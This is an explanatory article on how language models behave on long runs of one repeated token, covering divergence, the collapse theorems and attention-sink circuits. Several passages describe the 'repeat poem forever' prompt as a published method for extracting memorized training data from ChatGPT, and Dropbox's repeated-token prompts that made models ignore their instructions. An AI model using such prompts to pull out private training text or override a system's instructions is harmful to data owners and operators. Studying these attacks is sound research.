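# How language models behave on long runs of a repeated token

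## What happens when a language model reads or writes one token many times?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Models often fail at repeating a single token, though this should be one of the easiest tasks for them. A model told to write "poem" forever may do so several hundred times, then produce nonsense, a paragraph on another subject or, occasionally, a passage copied word for word from its training text. Engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox encountered a version of the problem in April 2023, during a security review of products that used OpenAI's models. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT and two generations of Meta's LLaMA models among those with the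 problem.

### Where the run stands

A run, meaning the same token many times in a row, can arise in three ways. The user can put the run in the prompt, for example by pasting "poem poem poem" for thousands of tokens. The user can type the word once and tell the model to repeat it forever, in which case the model writes the run. Or the prompt can do both, with the order to repeat followed by many copies of the word. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) give a sample prompt for each in *Bye Bye Bye*, Dropbox's account of its later tests. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used the third kind in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, with fifty copies of "poem" after the order.

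A run of a repeated token can appear in the prompt or in the model's own output. When it is in the prompt, the user has fixed its length before the model writes anything, and the question is how the run affects the model's handling of the rest of the prompt. When the model writes the run, the length is part of the result, because the model could have written a different token at any step. The cases overlap because a model takes its own output as input at each step. Once it has written "poem" 500 times, it has a run of 500 in its input, much as if a user had pasted it there. Even so, applying findings about prompts to generated text requires separate evidence. *When More Becomes Less* (2026), for instance, measures how repetition in a prompt changes a model's prediction of a single next token, and leaves open whether the same pattern appears in free-form generation.

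Models also produce runs and loops when nobody asks for them. *LZ Penalty* (2025) reproduces a screenshot of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck in a meaningless repetition while handling a request in the code editor Cursor. Such loops are uncommon in the leading services, but repetition tends to persist once it has begun, as *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) points out.

### What comes out

Nasr and colleagues call an output divergent if the model first performs the repetitive task correctly, then departs from it and keeps generating text. By that definition, a model has not diverged if it repeats the word until it reaches its length limit or if it declines the task.

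Some models repeat text faithfully for a long time. Breitenbach and Wood told GPT-4 to repeat the phrase "poem secret" forever and received more than 10,700 tokens of it before the connection timed out. GPT-4 may have kept going because the phrase is two tokens long. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the 2025 paper, reports that ChatGPT never diverged when asked to repeat words of more than one token. It either kept repeating the word or replied that "it would not be productive" to do so. Repeated text in the prompt can have a different effect, since Dropbox later got divergent text by pasting in two-token strings thousands of times. Models repeat single tokens less reliably. All twelve open models in the 2025 paper diverged, at rates as far apart as 32% for OPT 1.3B and 85% for Pythia 1.4B,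 both small models.

Other outputs move away from the repeated word gradually, with each new word closely related to the one before it. An appendix to Yona and colleagues' paper shows text from LLaMA-1, a 2023 model, on runs of "poem". In one output, the word repeats for a while, then commas and the occasional "and" appear between the copies, followed by "poems", "poetry" and "rhymes", and finally "rhyming", which then keeps repeating.

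A second LLaMA-1 output in the same appendix breaks off more sharply. After a few last copies of "poem", each on its own line, the model writes "The 19th century was a time of great change in the United States". It adds three more sentences about the Industrial Revolution and a growing population, then enters a longer loop, alternating the last two sentences until the output ends. GPT-3.5 did something similar in a Dropbox test in October 2023, before OpenAI began to filter such prompts. Given 16,000 copies of "dog" followed by a question about the meaning of life, it answered "It is to be a good person." over and over until it reached its length limit.

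Often the new text has no apparent connection to the prompt. When Dropbox sent GPT-3.5 a prompt with 3,500 copies of "accomplishment" and a question about the context provided, the model responded by discussing the health of dogs. Nasr and colleagues report that much of what ChatGPT wrote after it diverged was nonsense.

In a small fraction of cases, though, the text after the break is a copy of training data. After repeating "poem" or "book", ChatGPT produced verbatim paragraphs from novels and complete poems, including Poe's "The Raven". In 2023 Nasr and colleagues turned this into a method for extracting training data. They call a training text extractably memorized if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model reproduce it word for word, but they count only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. To tell whether an output is memorized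 or merely unrelated, one therefore needs the training data or a very large body of similar text to search. Meta has not published LLaMA's training data, so the passage on the 19th century could be either.

Runs of ten or so tokens also cause mistakes, but apparently of a different kind from those in the long runs above. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small open models the word "apple" ten times and asked how often it appeared. Three got it wrong; Llama-3.2-1B answered 8. Yet a linear probe, a simple regression fitted to the model's internal numbers, could recover the right count at every layer past the input, and attention had not collapsed onto a few of the copies. At ten tokens, then, the model still holds the information, but a late layer overwrites it before the output. With hundreds or thousands of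 copies, there is reason to think the information itself is lost.

### How the model computes the next token

Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has roughly 100,000 different tokens, and its divisions can look arbitrary. Breitenbach and Wood point out that "accomplishment" with a space in front of it is one token, number 61238, while the same word without the space splits into three ("accom", "pl" and "ishment"). Whether repeating a word produces a run of the same token can therefore depend on a space that the user hardly notices.

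The model next looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. All copies of a token start from the same vector. A stack of layers, 32 in the smallest LLaMA-2, then updates the vectors one layer at a time. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Both add their results to the hidden state, so its earlier contents remain unless an addition cancels them. This architecture is a decoder-only transformer, in which each token can use information from itself and earlier tokens but not from later ones.

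Attention is the part on which most explanations of the phenomenon turn. From the hidden state $x_i$ at position $i$ the model computes three vectors by multiplying with matrices it learned in training: a query $q_i = W_q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_k x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v x_i$. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values, passed through one more matrix:

$$\text{Attention}(x_i) = W_{proj} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^{\top} k_j / \sqrt{d'}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i^{\top} k_m / \sqrt{d'}\right)}$$

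The product $q_i^{\top} k_j$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, and $d'$, the length of the query and key vectors, is there only to keep the scores moderate. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with different matrices.

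Two properties of the formula matter for runs. First, softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every earlier position gets some weight, however poor the match, and a thousand small weights can add up to a large one. Second, the condition $j \le i$, known as the causal mask, prevents tokens from attending to later ones. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1.

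Each of an MLP's many neurons has input weights, which determine which hidden states activate it, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the hidden state. A single neuron can add a very large amount.

Apart from the mask, nothing in the attention formula depends on word order, so models need a position encoding to supply it. The LLaMA and Mistral models that Yona and colleagues studied use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A rotation changes a vector's direction but not its length. RoPE doesn't rotate the values $v_j$, so in the first layer, a hundred copies of "poem" have different queries and keys, but every copy contributes the same value to the average.

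Many models also put a special beginning-of-sequence (BoS) token, which stands for no word, in front of every text. Because this token comes first, the causal mask lets it attend only to itself.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely candidates. The model adds the new token to the end of the input and repeats the computation until it produces a token that marks the end or reaches its length limit. With greedy decoding, the same prompt should give the same text every time, and Venkatesh did get identical answers from ten repetitions of each prompt. With sampling, a token that is improbable at any one step can still be drawn at every step of a long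 run. The same prompt can also end differently on different tries, which is why Nasr and colleagues sent ChatGPT their prompts many times and searched through the results.

### Base models and aligned models

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token over a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training, first on following instructions and then on giving answers that people rate highly, produces an aligned model, which acts as an assistant and refuses some requests. A chat service also wraps the user's message in a fixed format, with a system prompt from the operator and markers that show whose turn it is. The reply therefore always begins as the assistant's answer, and the user cannot simply have the model continue a text. When Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write out the start of a passage about the BBC and continue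 it, it apologized that the information was incomplete.

The same run of "poem" therefore puts the two kinds of model in different situations. For a base model, it is text to continue, and another "poem" is a sensible continuation. An aligned model receives it as a message from a user who presumably wants something. Nasr and colleagues interpret divergence in ChatGPT as an escape from alignment training, after which the model goes back to continuing text in the style of the internet. This describes the change well enough but doesn't explain what causes it.

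A full account has to start inside the model. When GPT-3.5 ignores a question that came before a long run, the most likely reason is that the hidden states after the run are nearly the same whatever the question was, but this doesn't explain why attention makes them so similar. A full account also has to explain why repetition ends. After a model has written "poem" three hundred times, the context strongly favors writing it again, yet the model eventually writes a different token. Answering both questions would still not explain why the text that follows is sometimes an exact copy of "The Raven" rather than more nonsense.

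## Why does a long run of one token make a transformer's internal representations converge?

The representations converge because each attention head computes a weighted average. As copies of a token accumulate, they take up nearly all the weight, so the average moves toward the value of a single copy. The text before the run still affects the average, but less and less.

### One attention layer

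Take a text of $k$ prefix tokens, the instructions for example, followed by $n$ copies of "poem", and consider what the first layer computes at the last copy. In this layer the copies share one value vector $v$. Write $w$ for the total weight that the last copy gives to the prefix. The copies then have $1-w$ between them, and the average is

$$(1-w)\,v + \sum_{j \le k} \alpha_j v_j \;=\; v + \sum_{j \le k} \alpha_j (v_j - v), \qquad w = \sum_{j \le k} \alpha_j$$

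The output does not depend on how the last copy divides the weight $1-w$ among the copies. The prefix affects it only through the sum on the right, whose norm is at most $w$ times the largest distance between a prefix token's value and $v$.

To see how large $w$ can be, suppose every score lies between $-M$ and $M$. The softmax formula makes each prefix token's weight a fraction, with a numerator of at most $e^{M}$ and a denominator that adds up $n+k$ terms of at least $e^{-M}$ each. One prefix token therefore gets at most $e^{2M}/(n+k)$, and all $k$ of them together get

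$$w \;\le\; \frac{k}{n+k}\,e^{2M} \;<\; \frac{k}{n}\,e^{2M}$$

With the prefix and $M$ fixed, doubling the length of the run halves this limit.

The table below applies the formula to a prefix of 20 tokens. In the middle column all scores are equal, so the prefix gets $k/(n+k)$ of the weight. In the right-hand column each prefix token scores about 3.9 higher than each copy, so it gets $e^{3.9}$, or about 50, times the weight of a copy.

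| Copies in the run | Prefix weight, equal scores | Prefix weight, prefix tokens favored 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 9% |

Favoring the prefix delays the decline but doesn't stop it. The prefix's share of attention now falls to 2% after 50,000 copies rather than 1,000. Trained models strongly favor some tokens over others, which is one reason they can keep track of a prefix through longer runs than they could if all attention scores were equal.

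A prefix also loses attention as ordinary text gets longer. *LaPA²* (2025), a paper on steering long generated texts with a fixed prefix, reports that measured attention to the prefix closely follows $C/(t+D)$, where $t$ is the number of tokens generated so far and $C$ and $D$ are constants fitted to the data. In ordinary text, the weight that the prefix loses goes to tokens with many different values, so the average picks up information about them. In a run, that weight goes to more copies of $v$, so the output approaches a single vector that depends only on the repeated token.

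### One more copy

As the run gets longer, the prefix's attention weight $w$ falls slowly, but the change in $w$ from each added copy shrinks much faster. With 20 prefix tokens and equal scores, going from 1,000 copies to 1,001 changes $w$ from 20/1,020 to 20/1,021, a difference of about 0.00002. For $k$ prefix tokens and a long run of $n$ copies, $w$ is roughly $k/n$ and the change is roughly $k/n^2$.

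Computers store hidden states with limited precision. Many models use bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. A change of 0.00002 is about 400 times smaller than that gap, so adding it to a number near 1 usually leaves the stored number unchanged. Even if the prefix tokens are favored 50 to 1, the change at 1,000 copies is only 0.00025, about a thirtieth of the gap.

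This comparison is rough, because the gaps are narrower between smaller numbers and a tiny change will occasionally push a number across a rounding boundary. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the size used in the smallest LLaMA-2, a change of 0.00002 would push about ten of them across a boundary if all were near 1. The two stored states may therefore differ, but the difference is mostly rounding noise, and a later layer would have trouble using it to tell 1,000 copies from 1,001. The calculation also holds the scores fixed. RoPE rotates the last copy's query a little further at each new position, which can change the prefix's scores, and so $w$, by more than 0.00002, but $w$ still can't exceed $(k/n)e^{2M}$.

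### Two theorems

The argument so far covers one layer. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved a result for whole transformers and named the effect representational collapse. They compare two texts. One has $n$ tokens and ends in some token $a$, and the other is the same text with one more $a$ at the end. The theorem assumes that

- all token representations are bounded, meaning that their size stays under some fixed limit, and
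- the information that the position encoding gives about two tokens fades to zero as the distance between them grows.

Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the final hidden states of the two texts differ by less than $\varepsilon$ once $n$ is large enough. The rest of the text need not be repetitive. For example, the two texts could be a novel ending in "poem" and the same novel ending in "poem poem". Barbero and colleagues need the last token to be a repeat because of the residual connection, which adds each layer's result to the token's existing hidden state. If the two texts ended in different tokens, the residual connection would carry that difference forward.

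Yona and colleagues compare a fixed prefix of $k$ tokens followed by $n$ copies of a token with a text that contains only that token, without a beginning-of-sequence token. They prove (Theorem 4.1) that as $n$ goes to infinity, the hidden state of the last copy converges to the hidden state of the token alone. The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary, a bounded position encoding that acts only on queries and keys (such as RoPE), and layers that increase the difference between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. For one layer, the attention outputs differ by at most $2rk\,e^{\delta}/n$, where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ is the largest possible gap between two scores ($2M$ in the notation above). A token alone can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value $v$. In a long run, almost all the attention goes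 to copies of the token, so the output is an average close to $v$.

The two results are easy to confuse because both concern repeated tokens and a difference that shrinks to zero. Barbero and colleagues show that a text with $n$ copies of the token becomes hard to tell apart from the same text with $n+1$ copies. This does not imply that the states converge as $n$ grows, since successive steps can shrink toward zero while the total distance keeps growing, as it does for the logarithm of $n$. The state loses the information about whether there is one more copy, but this does not imply that it loses information about the earlier text, which both texts share. It is known to follow that a model cannot count correctly at every length, because for a large enough finite $n$ it must give the wrong count for at least one of the two texts.

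Yona and colleagues find that, in a long run of one token, the state of the last copy approaches the state of that token standing alone, whatever text precedes the run. If two texts open with different instructions and then both repeat "poem", their final states both come close to that of "poem" alone, and therefore to each other. The last copy's state then no longer reflects the instructions.

Given the rates above, these losses probably happen at very different run lengths. With a prefix of 20 tokens and equal attention scores, the prefix still gets 29% of the attention weight after 50 copies, and a fifty-first copy lowers that share by only 0.4 percentage points.

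The assumption about position encodings is needed only where the earlier text can grow without limit. Each extra token at the end puts the last position one step further from everything before it, and if this kept changing the scores of distant tokens, the attention weights for the two texts might never agree. Barbero and colleagues give an example: if the scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one text and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other, the absolute differences between the two sets of weights add up to about 0.92 at every even length, out of a possible 2. They took their condition from claims in the paper that introduced RoPE, but concede that RoPE may not always meet it and leave a precise treatment to future work. Instead, they simulated a single untrained layer with random queries and keys, and collapse occurred at similar lengths with every position encoding they tried. This makes the condition plausible,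 but the simulations can't show how trained heads use position. Yona and colleagues avoid the problem because their prefix has a fixed length and the $k/n$ limit holds however the scores vary within their bounds.

### What the measurements show

Barbero and colleagues tested their prediction on Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They gave the model pairs of sequences that differed by a single final 1, asked how many 1s each sequence contained, and measured the distance between the two last-layer states. When the sequences contained only 1s, the distance was close to machine precision, the smallest difference the number format can represent, at a length of around 50. When the earlier digits were random, the distance still fell as the sequences got longer, but it collapsed later.

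The figure of 50 fits the simple arithmetic above, where the fifty-first copy changes the prefix's weight by 0.004, half the gap between bf16 numbers just above 1. Some of this agreement is probably luck, because Gemma has many layers and its scores are certainly not equal. The comparison with random digits is more informative. It shows that repetition speeds up the collapse but isn't necessary for it, as the theorem implies. In another test, the model had to copy a long string of ones. The states converged when the string was unbroken and stayed well apart when Barbero and colleagues put a comma after every third digit.

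When Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, was asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a single zero, it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the two strings the model confuses end in different digits and the question follows them. Adding the hint that the digit was "not necessarily a 1" improved the answers considerably, so the model must have retained enough information about the zero for a better prompt to recover it.

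The evidence for Theorem 4.1 is narrower. Yona and colleagues fed LLaMA-2 a single token with nothing before it and recorded the output of the first attention layer. They then fed it a beginning-of-sequence token, the words "some prefix:" and 500 copies of the same token, and measured how far the first layer's output was from the recorded one. They did this for "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla", and each time the distance clearly shrank as the copies accumulated. The prefix was only a handful of tokens long, so if all tokens had equal attention scores, it would get about 1% of the attention weight after 500 copies.

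This confirms the one-layer argument in a trained model, but not the theorem for all 32 layers. Yona and colleagues note that the first attention layer of LLaMA-2 behaved differently from those of the other models they studied. They also found that repeating some tokens in LLaMA-2, including "bit" and "dust", did not turn the copies into attention sinks, although the first token of a text normally becomes one. Convergence therefore does not have the same effect for every token, at least at the lengths they tried.

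### Large learned scores

If training could make the factor $e^{2M}$ as large as a text required, a head could keep attending to the instructions in the text through a run of any length. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is impossible for a model with fixed weights and a finite vocabulary. The vectors that enter the first layer come from a finite list. Attention averages vectors, so its outputs stay within the region spanned by its inputs, and an MLP is continuous, so it maps a bounded region to another bounded region. The scores in every layer therefore stay within limits that do not depend on the length of the text. In a long enough text, every token's weight in every head that attends to the whole text falls below any chosen threshold.

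The run may have to be very long before the representations converge, however. According to a calculation in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a token needs a score about $\ln N$ higher than the average of the others to keep half the attention among $N$ tokens. That lead is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million, so a moderate increase in the lead can offset a very large increase in length.

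Veličković and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores in each head of two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, with maximums of 14.8 and 32.7. A head with a gap of 5.8 can keep half its attention on one token among at most 330 or so, while a head with a gap of 14.8 could in principle do so among more than a million. In models like these, many heads should stop attending mainly to the prefix within a few hundred copies, and a few may keep attending mainly to it in any context the model accepts.

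The proven limit gives little information about particular lengths. For a prefix of 20 tokens and a gap of 5.8, $(k/n)e^{2M}$ is above 1 until the run has about 6,700 copies, so it rules out nothing for shorter runs. It falls below 1% only at around 670,000 copies. The limit is so loose because it assumes the worst case, in which every prefix token has the highest possible score and every copy the lowest. Under the assumptions above, it is proved that a model eventually converges, but the length at which it does so is known only from measurements.

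Training could in principle produce larger gaps, but it seems to make heads only as sharp as the training data require. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused on the right item at those sizes, but spread its attention more and more evenly as they kept doubling the number of items. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document among a million tokens of text to the same spreading.

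The convergence depends on softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives an example in which the difference between two representations goes to zero under softmax but stays above zero under α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero.

### Depth and normalization

After the first layer, the copies are no longer identical. With 20 prefix tokens and equal attention scores, the tenth copy put 67% of its attention on the prefix in that layer, and the thousandth put 2%. The second layer therefore averages over some copies that still hold much information about the prefix and others that hold almost none.

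The published proof of Theorem 4.1 goes from one layer to the next as if a layer's output at the last position depended only on the last token's state, but it depends on the states of all positions. The conclusion can still be proved with a little more work. By the one-layer result, the $i$-th copy lies within some constant times $1/i$ of the limit. The second layer gives no single copy more than a constant times $1/n$ of its attention, so the attention-weighted sum of the copies' deviations is at most a constant times $(1 + \ln n)/n$, which still goes to zero. The same step works for every further layer, with another logarithmic factor and a larger constant each time.

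The convergence is slower with a second layer, though, because early copies relay the prefix to later ones. In the example with 1,000 copies, the last copy gets 2% of its second-layer average directly from the prefix and almost 8% more through the earlier copies, counting only what attention carries, for a total of nearly 10%. At 10,000 copies the total is 1.4%, compared with 0.2% after one layer.

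Depth weakens the prefix's influence in another way. Each layer adds its result to the hidden state, so the state tends to grow, and an early layer's contribution becomes a smaller part of what a late layer reads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calls this dilution along the depth and notes that it matters for long texts because information from far back usually enters in the early layers.

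Both effects differ from rank collapse, in which the hidden states of different tokens in one text become more alike with each layer. *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) separates rank collapse from collapse with length and explains that transformers counter rank collapse mainly with residual connections and normalization. Residual connections help much less in a run because they preserve each token's own vector, and the last copy's own vector is the same after 1,000 copies as after 1,001, whatever the prefix was.

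Normalization layers rescale each hidden state to a standard size before the next computation. This doesn't change the limit either, since two nearly equal vectors remain nearly equal after rescaling unless both are close to zero. Normalization also makes it harder for a head to escape the limit. Long hidden states would produce large scores, but normalization fixes their length. Large scores then have to come from large entries in the query and key matrices, as Veličković and colleagues observe, and training tends to keep those entries small.

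### Finite length

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts, such as runs of different finite lengths, almost never produce exactly the same final hidden state. The result covers decoder-only transformers with a limited context whose components are smooth functions of their weights. If the weights start from ordinary random values and gradient descent trains them for any finite number of steps, the probability of such a collision is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared billions of pairs of states in six language models. They found no distance below 0.000001, their threshold for a collision, and the smallest distances were far above it.

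The result from Nikolaou and colleagues does not contradict the collapse theorems. They show that the distance between two states is not exactly zero, while the collapse theorems show that it can become arbitrarily small. Prompts that differ in content are also much easier to tell apart than "poem" repeated 1,000 times and "poem" repeated 1,001 times. And the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues assumes exact arithmetic. They name quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory and time, as one way to produce collisions, and Barbero and colleagues expect it to make long runs indistinguishable sooner. A difference between states affects the next token only if later computations can use it, and a difference far below the rounding error is of little use even if it exists in exact arithmetic.

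The theorems concern only the end of the run. The causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the prefix tokens' hidden states, so these are the same after 10,000 copies of "poem" as before the first. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the exact input text from the hidden states of all positions at a given layer. The instructions in the prefix therefore remain encoded in the hidden states at the end of a long run, but the last copy of "poem" gives them so little weight that they barely affect the next token.

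## Why does the model treat a repeated token like the first token of a text?

By Theorem 4.1, the last copy in a long run has nearly the same hidden state as the token would have on its own. A token on its own is the first token of its text, and language models process the first token in a special way. After enough copies of "poem", they process the next copy like a first token, even in the middle of a text. Yona and colleagues traced this behavior in LLaMA-2 to a circuit, a few connected parts of the network that do one job together. Four studies from 2026 support most of their account but show that some of it holds only for certain models.

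### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so a head must put them somewhere even when no token is useful to it. Trained models usually put most of the weight on the first token, which becomes an attention sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) counts a position as a sink for a head if it gets more than 30% of the head's attention, averaged over that position and all later ones. On 64-token passages from Wikipedia, the first token was a sink for 93% of the heads in LLaMA-2 7B, while the sixteenth was a sink for almost none.

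Attending to a sink changes little, because the sink's value vector is very short. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the lengths of value vectors in Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on a text that starts "Once upon a time". The value vector of "Once" had a length of 0.46, while those of the next 14 tokens had lengths between 2.6 and 4.8. When a later token puts most of a head's attention weight on "Once", the head therefore adds almost nothing to that later token's hidden state and is in effect switched off for it.

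Models depend heavily on the first token's unusual state. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues set the largest numbers in that state to zero before attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. The model's accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, fell from 80% to 49%, about what guessing would give.

A token can become a sink because it is the BoS token or because it comes first. When Kiya and colleagues swapped the BoS token with the sixteenth token, the BoS token was still a sink for 76% of LLaMA-2's heads, and the ordinary token now in first place was a sink for 92%. Mistral 7B depends more on the BoS token. The first position was a sink for 98% of its heads with a BoS token but only 3% without one.

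### How LLaMA-2 singles out the first token

RoPE doesn't add a token's position to its hidden state, so LLaMA-2 must detect the first token some other way. Kiya and colleagues checked that RoPE was not responsible for this detection by giving the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. The share of LLaMA-2's heads with an attention sink at the first token hardly changed.

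According to Yona and colleagues, the model detects the first token by relying on the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones. In the first attention layer of LLaMA-2, a token's query is nearly at right angles to its own key, so their product is close to zero and other tokens tend to score higher. If each different token scores 4 higher, it gets about 55 times the weight. The fifth token of an ordinary sentence then puts less than 0.5% of its attention on itself, and its output consists almost entirely of other tokens' values. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value.

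Yona and colleagues found that after the first attention layer, the hidden states of first tokens and those of all later tokens form two groups with a clear gap between them. The input weights of a single neuron in the first layer's MLP separate the two groups perfectly.

In the second layer's MLP, a sink neuron responds to the mark and adds a very large vector to the first token's hidden state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out why the response is so strong. A neuron in a LLaMA-type MLP multiplies two readings of its input, each taken with its own weights. In the neurons responsible, the two sets of weights are nearly parallel, so the product is close to a square. For each of the few coordinates $k$ of the hidden state that become very large,

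$$\text{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^{\top} h)^2$$

where $h$ is the token's hidden state after normalization, $\lambda_k$ is a large constant and $s$ is a direction fixed by the weights, nearly the same for all these coordinates. A state that points along $s$ gets enormous numbers in a few coordinates, known as massive activations, while most other states get almost nothing. Sun and colleagues locate this step in the second layer's MLP of LLaMA-2 7B, where Yona and colleagues found their sink neurons.

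After the normalization that comes before each attention layer, the few huge coordinates make up nearly all of the state's length, and the differences between enlarged tokens almost disappear. These tokens therefore have nearly the same key, and they attract attention because many heads have learned queries that match it, not because of their size alone. If a copy of "poem" is enlarged in the same way, later layers get very little information from it that is specific to "poem".

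### What a run does to this circuit

In a run, the first-layer heads that give little weight to the current token also give little weight to its copies. When the run follows a prefix, the early copies therefore attend mostly to the prefix in these heads. The copies get more total weight than the prefix only once there are enough of them.

A rough calculation indicates how many copies this takes. Suppose that only a BoS token precedes the run and that it gets 55 times the weight of each copy. The tenth copy then takes 15% of its output from the run, the hundredth 65% and the thousandth 95%. The enlargement grows more slowly than these shares because the sink neuron responds to the square of the component along $s$. If only the copies' share contributes along $s$, the three copies get about 2%, 42% and 90% of the full enlargement. The factor of 55 is invented, but the mechanism implies that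 the enlargement is small at first and grows over hundreds of copies, and that longer prefixes delay it.

If no other text comes before the repeated token, the model treats every copy like the first token, starting with the second. Each copy can attend only to itself and identical tokens, so its output is the same as the first token's.

Different tokens can have the same effect. Yona and colleagues found that, for many tokens in LLaMA-2, the output of one first-layer head is enough to mark the token as a first token. The head depends on the group the token belongs to. Word fragments such as "Sch" and "Com" rely on head 4, while words such as "elements" and "description" rely on head 30. If a head gives little weight to every token in its group, two different tokens from the same group with nothing before them should both be marked. When Yona and colleagues tried "Sch Com", the hidden states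 after the second layer had norms, or lengths, of 18.4 and 16.5, far above those of any other token except BoS.

### The evidence from long runs

In LLaMA-2, Yona and colleagues measured the norm of a repeated token's hidden state after the second layer for three words. The norm rose with the number of copies and approached that of the BoS token. The same rise occurred in LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and Mistral at their own sink layers. The average norm of tokens from Shakespeare's plays was far lower.

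To find the neurons responsible, the researchers ranked MLP neurons by how much each added to the hidden state of the beginning-of-sequence (BoS) token. They then ablated the top candidates by setting their outputs to zero, and kept those whose removal sharply reduced the hidden-state norms of repeated tokens. Because they selected the neurons for this effect, the reduction isn't an independent test of the neurons' role. But the candidates came from the BoS token alone, and ablating one or two of them reduced the norms of both the BoS token and the repeated tokens. This is good evidence that the same neurons enlarge both.

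The ablation measured norms, not the text the models generated, so it shows that the sink neurons make the repeated tokens in a run resemble first tokens, but not that this resemblance causes divergence. Yona and colleagues' later edit of the circuit gives more direct evidence on that question.

They also report how many copies it took to create a sink in each model.

| Model | Copies needed | Layer of the sink neurons, counting from 1 | Neuron indices |
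|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 3 | 7003 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | 7890, 10411 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 | 7310, 8572 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | 198, 2427 |

These numbers are best read as orders of magnitude, because the prefix, the repeated word and the threshold for calling something a sink can all change them. Each newer LLaMA model needed more copies, but three models are too few to tell whether longer training contexts or something else caused this.

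Yona and colleagues also compared attention in layers 2, 3, 17 and 31 of LLaMA-2. Copies of "the" received about as much attention as the first token does in an ordinary sentence. This can't be true of every copy in a long run, because the attention weights at each position sum to 1. A thousand enlarged copies may together receive most of a head's attention, but each copy's share will be small.

### Words and models that don't fit

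Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" created no sink in LLaMA-2. These are three of the six tokens in "Another one bites the dust", the phrase Yona and colleagues used for their ablation with 1,200 repeats, so the test depends mostly on "one", "es" and "the". Yona and colleagues conclude that other factors must be involved but do not name any.

Sun and colleagues placed every token in LLaMA-2 7B's vocabulary at the start of a text, and 31,887 of the 32,000 developed massive activations. The 113 exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, so "bit" and "dust" are probably not among them. By Theorem 4.1, if "dust" develops massive activations on its own, a long enough run of "dust" after a prefix should too. Most likely, the first-layer heads give the prefix more attention for these words than for others, and the runs were too short to overcome this.

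Yona and colleagues found sink neurons in all four models. LLaMA-2's first attention layer behaved differently from the others, however, so the first-layer mechanism may be particular to that model. It is less clear how the other three detect the first token.

### Runs with nothing in front of them

If the circuit works as described, every copy in a text made of one repeated token should look like a first token. Fu and colleagues tested this on two models outside Yona and colleagues' set. They gave Qwen3-4B the word "sink" 15 times in a row and measured the query, key and value vectors at each position. The value vectors all had a length of 0.46, the same as "Once" at the start of the ordinary text. The query vectors all had a length of about 1.46, also matching "Once", while those of later tokens in the ordinary text had lengths between 6.1 and 8.2. The pattern also held in BLOOM, an open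 multilingual model, where the value vectors had a length of 0.13 at every position in the run, compared with 0.15 for the first token of ordinary text and at least 5.0 for later tokens.

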